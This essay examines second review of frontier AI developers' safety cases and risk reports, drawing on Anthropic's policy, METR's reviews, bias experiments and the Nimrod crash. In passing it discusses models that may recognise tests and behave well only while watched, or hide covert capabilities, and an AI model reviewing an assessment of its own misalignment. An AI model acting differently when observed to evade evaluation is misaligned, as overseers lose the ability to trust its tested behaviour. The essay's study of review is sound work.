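# Independent and adversarial second review of AI developers' safety-case evidence

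## What safety-case evidence is and who reads it a second time

Companies that build the most capable AI models now publish written arguments that those models are safe enough to use. The arguments rest on tests, monitoring records and staff judgement. In most cases the developer's own employees run the tests, decide which results matter and write the conclusion, and their employer wants to release the model. The evidence can still be sound, but a mistake that favours release may have fewer people looking for it than a mistake that would cause a delay. In a second review, people who did not write the argument examine it and its evidence. They may work elsewhere in the company. If the developer does not employ them, the review is external.

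A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice comes from older industries, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Before that, assurance mostly meant following fixed design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that after a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that rules gave companies little reason to think about the safety of the whole system. Under a safety case, reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

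A complete case also defines "safe enough" and states where the argument stops applying. In the illustrative sketch by Buhl and colleagues, risk becomes unacceptable when the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people reaches one in ten million. The sketch allows for one year of expected gains from better prompting and tools, and the developer has to write a new case once the model has improved by more than that.

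A risk report, which is looser than a safety case, is a developer's published account of the risks of its models and why it judges those risks acceptable. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, the company publishes one every three to six months, covering every model it has released and some that it uses only internally. A safety case has to conclude that a system is safe enough, but in a risk report the developer can concede that a model poses significant risk and still defend going ahead, because the benefits are large or because other developers' models impose much of the same risk anyway (Anthropic calls this second defence marginal risk analysis). The reader of a risk report therefore has to check both the estimate of the risk and the reason for accepting it, since the estimate can be sound even if the reason is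 poor.

### The parts of the argument

Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot reliably break into a well-defended company network. Before testing, the developer decided that any success rate under 20% would count as "cannot reliably". The evidence is that the model broke into ten of 100 simulated networks. The argument connecting this result to the claim is that the simulated networks resemble real ones, that 20% is a sensible threshold, and that the tests drew out the model's full ability (a process testers call elicitation).

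A defeater is a specific reason to doubt the claim, a piece of evidence, or the step between them. Suppose the testers gave the model one attempt at each network, but a real attacker could let it try ten times. If every attempt has an independent one-in-ten chance, the probability that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The claim then fails even though the developer ran the tests properly and counted correctly, because one attempt doesn't represent what an attacker would do. But if the model breaks into the same ten networks every time and never into the other ninety, the rate stays at 10% however many attempts it gets. A second reader can't tell from the total which case applies and would need the attempt-by-attempt records.

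Other defeaters could undermine the evidence, such as a bug in the scoring program, or refute the claim directly whatever the tests found, such as a log of the model repeatedly breaking into well-defended networks.

Weak elicitation has happened in practice. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations during the first year of its policy had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N (taking the best of several attempts) and chain-of-thought prompting (having the model write out its reasoning before answering). Anthropic judged the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models to be low, and began to track such gaps. It deserves credit for the disclosure, but it both found the defeater and decided how much it mattered.

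The connecting argument is also the easiest part to skip. Feakins and colleagues point to a published framework that goes straight from the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack to test evidence, without explaining why the evidence is enough. Their larger complaint is that safety cases for AI start too late. A test flight without a crash is only part of the reason an aircraft engine is safe to use; engineers also made careful decisions throughout its development. A case assembled just before release can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision. Buhl and colleagues note that even in industries with a long history of using safety cases, practitioners mostly consider them effective, but there is little empirical evidence that they are.

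Real reports have many more layers than the network example. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, splits its section on misalignment (the danger that models act on aims their developers did not intend) into eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The third is that severe, pervasive misalignment that the company is unaware of is very unlikely. This claim has four sub-claims, one of which rests on Anthropic's tests of how the models behave. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. That is a defeater for the behavioural tests, since a model that knows it is being tested could behave well only during the test. Anthropic identified this defeater itself, so the second reader has to judge whether "very unlikely" is still justified.

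### From the authors to the outside reader

In the process Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes the safety case, someone reviews it, and a decision-maker receives both the case and the review. The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 has more steps. Specialists inside the company assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues then comment on it, looking for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release goes ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose the board, receive the decision, the report and the internal feedback only afterwards. They have to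 approve a report only when marginal risk analysis plays a major part in the decision.

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team has served as an internal second reader. Anthropic (2025) asked that team and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, to review a pilot risk report on its model Claude Opus 4. Both endorsed the report's estimate of the risk but had doubts about some of the argument and evidence. Anthropic wrote that the people who prepared the report largely agreed with the reviews, though not with every concern, and chose to publish before settling the rest.

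The two reviews were not fully independent, because METR received an unredacted draft of the internal team's review along with the report. When METR (2026) reviewed a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic again supplied the internal team's draft. Sharing the draft is a sensible way to show an outside reviewer the report's weak points. But if both reviews then reach the same verdict, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between reviewers who had never seen each other's work.

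For its August 2026 report, Anthropic added an AI model as a second reader. Clubic, a French technology site, reported in *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* that an instance of Claude Mythos 5 reviewed the misalignment section before publication, with access to much of the company's internal messaging, confidential documents and source code. It finished in 24 minutes. Its review described the section as honest and broadly faithful to what Anthropic believed internally, but criticised one passage as more reassuring than the facts supported because it omitted the repeated failure of a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training. Mythos 5 is one of the models whose misalignment the section assesses, so its praise is weak evidence that the section is sound. Its criticism is still useful because staff can check it against the files.

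Under the Anthropic policy, external reviewers receive the report last, within a week of the board and the trust, and the company asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The board and the trust receive the report only after the executives have approved it, so a full outside review will normally arrive after the decision it examines, though Anthropic intends to move the review earlier. The policy requires such a review only when the trust asks for one, or when Anthropic itself concludes that a model has crossed its threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report also leaves out information that a safety researcher would need.

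That last condition depends on a judgement that outsiders may dispute. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also keep the decision inside the company. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group examines reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects. A board committee oversees the process. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a review of the safety case before external release once a model reaches a capability level the company has marked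 as critical. An internal governance body judges whether the case is good enough.

### Reading again and testing again

A second reader can recheck the developer's evidence or produce new evidence, and the two approaches catch different mistakes. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls the first confirmatory assessment and the second robustness assessment. A confirmatory assessor works within the developer's framework and may rerun selected tests, examine whether the tests measure what they should, or trace the reasoning from results to release. A robustness assessor uses different methods, including attacks on the model's safeguards.

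The network example shows why the choice matters. An assessor who reruns the developer's test, with one attempt per network, will get about 10% again and may correctly report that the result holds up, even though the claim is wrong. An assessor who studies the design should notice the single attempt without running anything. One who traces the reasoning might ask where the 20% threshold came from. An outside tester free to choose their own tests would probably have given the model ten attempts from the start, and might have found the higher rate without reading the safety case.

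None of these methods can replace all the others. As the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, reviewing the design cannot catch errors that arise only when the tests run, and reading documents shows how a safeguard should work, which may differ from how it works under stress. Outside testers vary in quality, and their methods take time and money.

Second review is mostly confirmatory, and its depth depends on the terms of access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report. They could judge whether its conclusions followed from the evidence it described, but they had no underlying records to check that description against. METR also had extensive non-public data when it reviewed the section on automated research.

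The word "confirmatory" is slightly misleading because it suggests that the second reader should agree. In an adversarial review, the second reader tries to show that the safety conclusion is wrong or unsupported. Some second readers take this approach. It differs from adversarial testing, which attacks the model, because the reviewer attacks the argument and may never use the model.

### Four sources of error

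Whether a second review helps depends on what went wrong in the first. Four sources of error are easy to confuse because each can make a report too reassuring.

Anchoring happens when the first number or conclusion people see pulls their later judgements towards it, whether or not they want it to be true. A reviewer who reads a draft that puts the chance of a serious incident at 2% might work through the evidence and settle on 3%. If the draft had said 20%, the same reviewer might have settled on 15%. A fresh reader can correct for this by making an estimate before seeing the draft's number, but not after starting with the executive summary.

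Confirmation bias is seeking, reading or weighing evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. A tester who is sure that a model can't break into networks might stop after a few prompts fail, when a colleague who expected success would have kept going. The bias can also reinforce unwelcome beliefs, as when someone convinced that the model is dangerous takes an ordinary software error as evidence of danger. The remedy is a reader who doesn't share the belief. Such a reader can be harder to find than one from another organisation, because professional evaluators of AI models may share many assumptions about what the models can do.

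In motivated reasoning, people judge evidence more leniently when they want the conclusion it supports. A manager might accept ten trials when the result clears the model for release, but ask for a hundred when the result would hold it back. A second reader who gains nothing from the result helps counter this, but one who owns shares in the company doesn't help much. This is why conflict-of-interest rules like Anthropic's bar reviewing organisations and individual reviewers from having a financial interest in the company. Fixing the number of trials before anyone sees a result also helps, even when the people judging the evidence have a stake in it.

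Organisational pressure can do damage even when everyone judges the evidence correctly. Suppose the second reader spots the single-attempt problem, reruns the test and reports 65%. The launch date is public, the company has already told customers that the model is safe, and a rival is about to release something similar. Executives add a paragraph on limitations and keep the conclusion. Or the reader expects this and softens the memo before sending it. A better-informed or less biased reader would change nothing here, because the company already had the right answer. The outcome might change if the reader had the power to publish the disagreement, take it to someone who doesn't answer to the executives, or stop the release. Anthropic's policy provides some of the first two powers. Its external reviewers may publish their concerns so long as they protect confidential information, and the board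 and the trust receive the internal feedback. The policy gives no reviewer, inside or outside the company, the power to stop a release.

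## Whether a preferred conclusion distorts review: experiments and past failures

Psychologists have tested several of these errors by giving people the same evidence and varying the context, such as a number they had just seen or the side that had hired them. The participants included estate agents, fingerprint examiners and auditors, so applying the results to AI companies requires some care. But experiments can separate errors that occur together in real accidents.

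### The pull of a first number

In the best-known demonstration of anchoring, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for their best guess. The median guess was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65, even though the number was irrelevant to the question. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

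One explanation is that people briefly consider whether the number might be right, which brings to mind facts that fit it. Those facts are then easier to recall when they make their own estimate. On this account, a reader who sees "a 2% chance of a serious incident" in a draft first thinks of the safeguards that would make 2% plausible. People mostly don't notice this happening, so deciding to ignore the number does little to prevent it.

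The basic anchoring effect has replicated well. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein and colleagues (2014) put four anchoring questions to more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found strong effects on all four. Their anchors were true statements, though, so they carried a little information. For example, some participants read that San Francisco is more than 1,500 miles from New York, and others that it is less than 6,000. The evidence for anchoring on arbitrary prices is weaker. In *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated an experiment on how much money people wanted for listening to an unpleasant noise and found a much weaker effect than the original.

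Professionals can be biased even when judging in their own field. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate*, Northcraft and Neale (1987) had estate agents in Tucson, Arizona, visit and value a house. Every agent received the same information packet except for the asking price, which was $65,900 in some packets and $83,900 in others. The agents given the low price valued the house at $67,811 on average, and those given the high price at $75,190. The $18,000 difference in asking price therefore moved their average valuation by about $7,400, or 41% of the difference, compared with 48% for business students. Few of the agents named the asking price among their main considerations.

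Unlike a number from a wheel of fortune, an asking price may reflect what the seller knows about the house, so an agent who moves a little towards it could be reasoning well. The same goes for a second reader who moves towards a developer's draft, since the people who wrote it have usually seen more of the evidence. But the agents seemed not to know how far they had moved, and that should worry a second reader. If 40% of a supposedly independent estimate comes from the draft, a decision-maker who weighs the two together will count part of the developer's opinion twice.

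### Fingerprint examiners and a misleading story

In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) gave five experienced fingerprint examiners a pair of prints each. They told the examiners that it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, after the 2004 Madrid train bombings, and asked them to ignore this and judge only the prints. Each pair actually came from the examiner's own past casework, and the examiner had declared it a match about five years earlier. Three now said that the prints did not match, one said that there was too little information to decide, and one stood by the original judgement.

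The study tested only five people and had no comparison group who looked again without the story. Ulery and colleagues (2012) provide a rough comparison in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*. They retested 72 examiners after about seven months, with no misleading context, and the examiners repeated 89% of their identifications. If each of Dror's examiners had an 11% chance of changing their mind anyway, the chance of at least four of the five doing so would be less than one in a thousand. Examiners would be more likely to change their minds about hard prints, but even with a 30% chance for each examiner, the chance of four or more changes would be only about 3%. Most of the changes that Ulery and colleagues recorded were to "inconclusive", whereas three of Dror's examiners reversed their conclusions completely.

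So the story very probably mattered. How much context matters in ordinary work is less clear. In a follow-up, *Why Experts Make Errors* (2006), Dror and Charlton gave six examiners eight of their own old cases each, half of them with added context such as a suspect's confession. The examiners changed six of the 48 decisions, four with the added context and two without it, which is too small a difference to show much. *Will the introduction of an emotional context affect fingerprint analysis and decision-making?* (2008), by Hall and Player, found no effect on final decisions. They gave 70 examiners in London the same mark and told some that it came from a murder and others that it came from a forgery. But a murder only raises the stakes and doesn't hint at whether the prints match, whereas the Mayfield story all but told the examiners the answer.

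The expectation also pushed the examiners away from their earlier conclusion, and none of them stood to gain from the change. The experiment therefore tests the effect of expectation more than motive, and it is as relevant to adversarial review as to a developer's own. A reviewer who is told that the safety case is probably wrong may start to see faults in sound evidence, much as these examiners stopped seeing matches.

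### Auditors and the side that hired them

Company auditors are closer to the position of a safety-case reviewer, because they check a company's account of itself and that company usually pays them. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, recruited 139 auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each read five short cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half of the auditors read that the company in the case had hired them as its external auditor. The rest read that they were working for an outside investor considering putting money into the company.

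Auditors working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, against 21% for those working for the investor. That comes to about two extra approvals for every five auditors. If the role made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time (p = 0.037). The auditors also worked out what the right accounting would be. Those working for the company again gave more favourable answers, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.081). The test statistic printed beside 0.081 would give a p-value just under 0.05, but the reported averages and spreads fit 0.081 better, so the statistic is probably a misprint.

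This is modest evidence on its own. It could also understate the effect in real audits, because the client was imaginary, nobody's fee depended on the answer, and nobody had to defend a decision to the client. The participants also had reason to be on guard. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had collapsed after being convicted of obstructing justice.

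One detail matters for the design of second reviews. Half of the auditors had to work out the right accounting before they decided whether to accept the company's version, and the others did the two tasks in the opposite order. The order made no detectable difference. Making your own estimate first is a sensible precaution against an anchor, but it may not help much if you already know whose side you are on. (An experiment with 130 people could easily miss a small benefit.)

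A second experiment by Moore and colleagues tested whether people can drop a partisan view when they have a reason to. The 112 participants, who were not professionals, worked in groups of four made up of a company's buyer, its seller and an agent for each. The agents first valued the company publicly, when they had a reason to favour their own side. They then gave a private valuation to the experimenter, who asked them to be as impartial as possible and paid a $3 bonus to anyone who came within $3 million of an expert panel's figure of $14 million. The private valuations still leaned towards the side they had represented. The bonus was small, but the agents had nothing to gain by shading a private answer, so the simplest explanation is that they believed their valuations.

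In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) use the term "moral seduction" to describe how professionals with a conflict of interest often don't know how far it has compromised them. If they are right, someone who wrote a safety case may give a sincere private opinion of it that is still biased.

### Leveson's objection to safety cases

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that this problem is built into the design of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she starts from the idea that people look for and interpret evidence in ways that fit their goal. Engineers asked to show that a system is safe will gather reasons to think so. If they were instead asked to show how it could kill someone, they would gather different evidence and read some of the same evidence differently.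 Leveson therefore wants safety analysis to begin with how a system could cause harm.

Her worry extends to the second reader. In *The Next Accident Awaits*, a 2014 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Andrew Rae summarised her view that a safety case leads the regulator to adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence, when it should be their adversary. A well-organised argument sets which questions its reader asks and in what order, so the reader may check every step and never think about a hazard that was left out.

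In the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, Leveson also describes what she calls a paperwork culture, in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and spend little time making it safe. Her example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 was flying a reconnaissance mission over Helmand Province in Afghanistan. Within 90 seconds of refuelling in mid-air, the crew had two warnings, one of fire in the bomb bay and one of smoke or hydraulic mist further back. They sent a mayday and turned towards Kandahar. They could not reach the fire, which was in a part of the lower fuselage with no automatic fire suppression. Six minutes after the first warning, a Harrier pilot saw the Nimrod explode at about 3,000 feet. All 14 people on board died.

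The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, to investigate. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the fire probably started when fuel overflowed during refuelling and met a hot-air duct. The danger had built up as one manufacturer fitted the duct in about 1969, and its successor extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and added permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. Haddon-Cave concluded that a carefully prepared safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

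The Ministry of Defence made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in 2002. Work on the Nimrod's safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the *London Review of Books* article *Normalisation of deviance*. BAE Systems, which had inherited the aircraft's design, carried out the first two phases, and the ministry's own Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

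*Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a training company's reproduction of Haddon-Cave's executive summary, describes a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This assumption turned the safety case into a form-filling exercise. Thirty years of flying is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If a fatal fire like XV230's happened on average once in every 50 years of the fleet's service, the fleet would still have about a 55% chance of getting through its first 30 years without one. The later years also differed from the earlier ones, because the aircraft were older and the air force was flying them harder. In November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a wake-up call.

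BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". These groups overlap, and hazard H73, which destroyed XV230, was in both. Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had finished the job, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open or unclassified. The project team had put a fairly junior person in charge and did not read BAE's reports carefully. When the team later dealt with the remaining hazards, it classed H73 as "Tolerable".

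QinetiQ, the second reader, never clarified its role and sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical handover meeting. It then signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft might have caught the problem, but Haddon-Cave (2017) says in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that none of them helped draw up the safety case and very few knew it existed.

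Leveson's diagnosis fits part of this story. People who start by assuming that an aircraft is safe will treat an open hazard as paperwork to tidy up. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, also describes a culture in the ministry that rewarded conformity over awkward questions. But confirmation bias can't explain the whole failure. BAE's concealment was dishonest. The ministry was going through years of cuts and reorganisation, and Haddon-Cave compared its condition to NASA's before it lost the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia. QinetiQ had no evidence to weigh because it hadn't opened the reports, although a reader could have counted the open hazards in them in an afternoon.

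This limits what any accident can prove about bias. Investigators also choose their cases because something went wrong. An equally complacent safety case for an aircraft that, by luck, never caught fire would not have had a two-year inquiry.

### Whether the method is to blame

Haddon-Cave called safety cases invaluable and recommended that the ministry keep them but rename them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. He wanted them to be short and easy to understand, with a major role for the people who operate the equipment. The Military Aviation Authority's manual *MASSC Issue 3* shows that Britain's armed forces kept the method, and its chapter on common pitfalls draws on the Nimrod case.

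Haddon-Cave also wanted the services or their regulator, not the manufacturer, to write the cases. This advice doesn't fully fit AI developers, because they are both manufacturer and operator. Developers who write a case "in-house" have the operator's knowledge that the Nimrod case lacked, but they also have the seller's interest that he wanted to avoid.

Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, accepts that confirmation bias is a problem in current practice but attributes it to how people use the method. In his proposed process, authors look for reasons why each layer of the argument might be wrong before they build the next. They treat a top-level statement such as "the infusion pump is adequately safe for routine use" as a proposal to test. This is a sensible answer to Leveson because it gives authors the second goal that she says they lack. However, the people who wrote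 the claim also think up the first round of challenges, before independent review, and an engineer who believes the aircraft is safe anyway may not think up very good ones. Hawkins demonstrates the process on a simplified insulin pump, which shows how it works but not whether it reduces bias.

Peter Ladkin, who has taught logical reasoning for decades and works closely with assessors of safety-critical systems, was more sceptical. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, another message to the safety engineers' list, Ladkin (2014) wrote that he could see no systematic bias in the six to twelve assessors he knew. He also pointed out that, with or without a formal safety case, an assessor faces much the same documents full of arguments and evidence, and perhaps a couple of the people who wrote them. Some companies submit the same material for the same equipment under both systems. If confirmation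 bias affects safety cases, it should affect civil aircraft certification just as badly.

The second argument is better. Anyone who blames the safety case in particular has to explain why people would read the same evidence differently if it were called something else, though the argument doesn't show that assessors are unbiased. Leveson can answer that the difference arises earlier, when the safety case's authors decide what to look for, and that Ladkin's argument is about assessors.

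His observation of colleagues is harder to use. He knows the work well, so it deserves more weight than an outsider's guess. But you can't detect bias in an assessor's verdict without knowing what the verdict should have been, or what the same assessor would have said in another role. In the hiring experiment, the auditors' bias appears only in the two groups' averages. A colleague who watched one auditor reject three or four cases out of five would have concluded only that the auditor was strict.

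Ladkin did see a different distortion, caused by vague wording. One standard lets companies reuse software that has proved itself in earlier use if the documentation is "adequate" and the new setting is "sufficiently close" to the old one. Few people know what would satisfy either phrase, so assessors come under pressure to accept weaker evidence than they should. He and his colleagues had spent nearly four years trying to define what counts as enough. AI developers' policies also rely on similarly vague words, and where they do, even an unbiased reviewer could approve a weak case because nothing in the policy clearly rules it out.

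Accident statistics haven't settled the argument. Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Peter Wilkinson replied to this claim in *Review of Leveson Paper*. The comparison is weak anyway, because drilling for oil at sea would be dangerous under any regulations, and governments may require safety cases where the danger is greatest.

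There is little direct evidence for or against safety cases as a method. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) wrote that researchers had shown it to be extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins more cautiously call the risk of confirmation bias a credible criticism, but like Buhl and colleagues, they find little evidence either way on whether safety cases work. They prefer to ask whether safety cases do better than the alternatives, since few safety practices have much proof behind them.

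### What writing the case does to researchers

In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research applies Leveson's worry to AI companies. He says that writing a safety case would probably harm researchers' judgement by making them argue that a model is safe. He thinks a company that failed to produce a good safety case would very likely carry on anyway. The document would then have no power to block anything, and pressure to make the company look as good as possible would add to the problem. He prefers risk reports, which need not conclude that a model is safe, though he accepts that companies could pressure the people who write them too.

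The negotiation experiment gives him some support. Its agents took a stranger's side for only a few minutes, yet doing so influenced what they later believed. But they also had an incentive to be partisan, so the result doesn't show what the wording of an assignment does by itself. A commenter on the post at Redwood Research's site doubted that the name would much change what people write, because calling the document a risk report gives them little new reason to discuss extreme dangers. Anthropic's August 2026 report is consistent with this doubt. It was a risk report, but the AI model that reviewed it still found a passage more reassuring than the facts supported.

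Writing the argument down can also expose its faults. Sam Bowman, who worked on Anthropic's first report of this kind, said in the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the team had expected to rest its case on three largely independent arguments, one of them about the limits of the model's abilities. They dropped the plan because they came to think it was not workable at the time. They still concluded that the risk was very low, which is to be expected whether the conclusion was true or the team had settled on it beforehand.

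### How far the results carry over

None of the experiments above involved AI researchers judging their own employer's model. Anchoring is probably the finding that best applies to that situation. It has appeared in many kinds of estimates, among professionals as well as students, and people have few firm facts for estimating the risk of a serious AI incident. A second reader who starts with the developer's figure will probably give an estimate closer to it than they otherwise would.

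Taking a side probably also affects how people review AI safety cases, but we can't assume the effect will be the same size. The eight-point gap among auditors came from a sentence about an imaginary client. Employees of an AI company have salaries, often shares, and colleagues whose work they would be criticising, which should make the effect stronger. But some people join safety teams because they fear the technology, and they may be quicker to believe a bad result than a good one. Evaluators whose reputations depend on finding problems also have a preferred conclusion.

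A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could give experienced evaluators the same file of test results and tell a random half that the model belonged to their employer and the other half that it belonged to a competitor. They could also show the developer's conclusion to half of each group. Comparing the four resulting groups would separate the effect of loyalty from the effect of seeing the developer's conclusion, which cannot be done from accounts of real reviews. The test would require evaluators who did not recognise the model and a company willing to let its staff take part.

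Reviewers of AI systems face a further difficulty that better motives would not remove. Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, reviewed the psychology of expert judgement for people who assess safety-critical software. He argued that experts earn trust by seeing many similar cases and learning which of their judgements were right. This can make them good at spotting flaws in a design, though they are worse at noticing what is missing. They can't learn in the same way to recognise a system that will fail less than once in a billion hours, because they won't have watched enough such systems for long enough. An expert who says a system will miss a very demanding target is therefore easier to believe than one who says it will meet the target, since the first has probably seen such failures before.

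AI reviewers who judge the chance of a catastrophe have no series of past catastrophes or near misses against which to check their sense of what "very low" looks like. By Strigini's reasoning, the doubts that METR and Anthropic's internal team raised about the pilot report on Claude Opus 4 deserve more weight than their endorsement of the report's risk estimate.

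## Choosing the second reader and settling what they may see and publish

People inside an AI company can see most of the evidence for a safety case, but many of them want the release to go ahead. Outsiders have less reason to want the release but usually see less of the evidence. The table compares six kinds of second reader as they normally work, though contracts vary widely.

| Reader | What they see | Who pays | What they can publish | What they are likely to miss |
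|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team outside the authors' reporting line | Nearly everything, including drafts and discussions | The developer | What the developer approves | Assumptions they share with the authors |
| Paid contractor | What the contract covers | The developer | Often only what the developer approves | Problems outside the question they are paid to answer |
| Non-profit evaluator | The report, plus any records the developer agrees to share | Mostly donors | Their own conclusions, after a check for confidential material | Evidence they don't know to ask for |
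| Government institute | What a voluntary agreement covers | Taxpayers | What the agreement and official secrecy allow | Company practices that the agreement leaves out |
| Embedded evaluator | Internal tools, records and staff, within limits | Donors or the developer | Their own conclusions, with redactions | Matters outside the agreed scope, and faults that come to look normal from inside |
| Outsiders with only the public text | The public report | Nobody, or their own employer | Anything they like | Whatever the developer left out |

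An internal team can follow the arguments behind a report as colleagues have them, and those arguments are hard to reconstruct from documents later. Under version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic also shows the complete report to at least 200 employees. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns in public.

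None of this lets an employee hand evidence to an outsider. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers over their contacts with someone outside the company. According to Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and denied firing them for speaking out. The three dispute this and say nobody told them in writing what information they had mishandled. Whoever is right, other employees now have a reason to hesitate before talking to an outside reviewer.

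Paying an outsider creates a different problem, because it can give them a financial reason to favour the developer. Stan Ventures, a marketing firm that summarised OpenAI's terms for outside testers, reports that OpenAI pays them in money or subsidised computing and never ties payment to a favourable result. That removes the most direct incentive, but a tester may still hope for another contract. To address this, Anthropic's policy calls for reviewers who have reasons to be candid. Its example of a bad choice is a team whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. A firm that earned 90% of its income from AI developers would not fit that example, although it might still fail the broader requirement to have reasons to be candid.

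METR, which takes part in every arrangement described below, is funded mostly by donations. It accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones. METR's *Updates* records that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it can displease a developer without putting its funding at risk. But it uses a lot of free model access from the companies, and it can't examine private evidence unless a company grants access. According to the Frontier Model Forum, few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, so companies don't have many alternatives to METR either.

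Government institutes may know things about weapons or cyberattacks that developers and private evaluators don't. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* describes agreements with the American and British institutes, but these are voluntary, so the company still decides whether to give the institutes access. The institutes are also not fully separate from the non-profits, because Britain's AI Security Institute helps fund METR.

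A reviewer's contract often matters more than the kind of organisation it is. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch, describes three tiers of outside evaluator at Anthropic. SecureBio, a biosafety non-profit in the lowest tier, does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. METR, also a non-profit, is so far the only evaluator in the top tier.

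Readers who have only the public text can write whatever they like about it, but they can be wrong about how confident the company is. In its public report in August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private numbers that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence may have been accurate, but someone who read only that sentence could easily have assumed a comfortable margin below two.

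### What company policy and the law require

Anthropic's duty to arrange an outside review depends first on whether a model has crossed its threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy takes to mean within a factor of five. The threshold is also crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would have at the old rate. In that case, AI must plausibly have caused much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to speed up further.

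Anthropic decides for itself whether this has happened. In July it clarified that steady progress would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. More people can trigger the second condition, which is that the public report is too heavily redacted. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each make that judgment.

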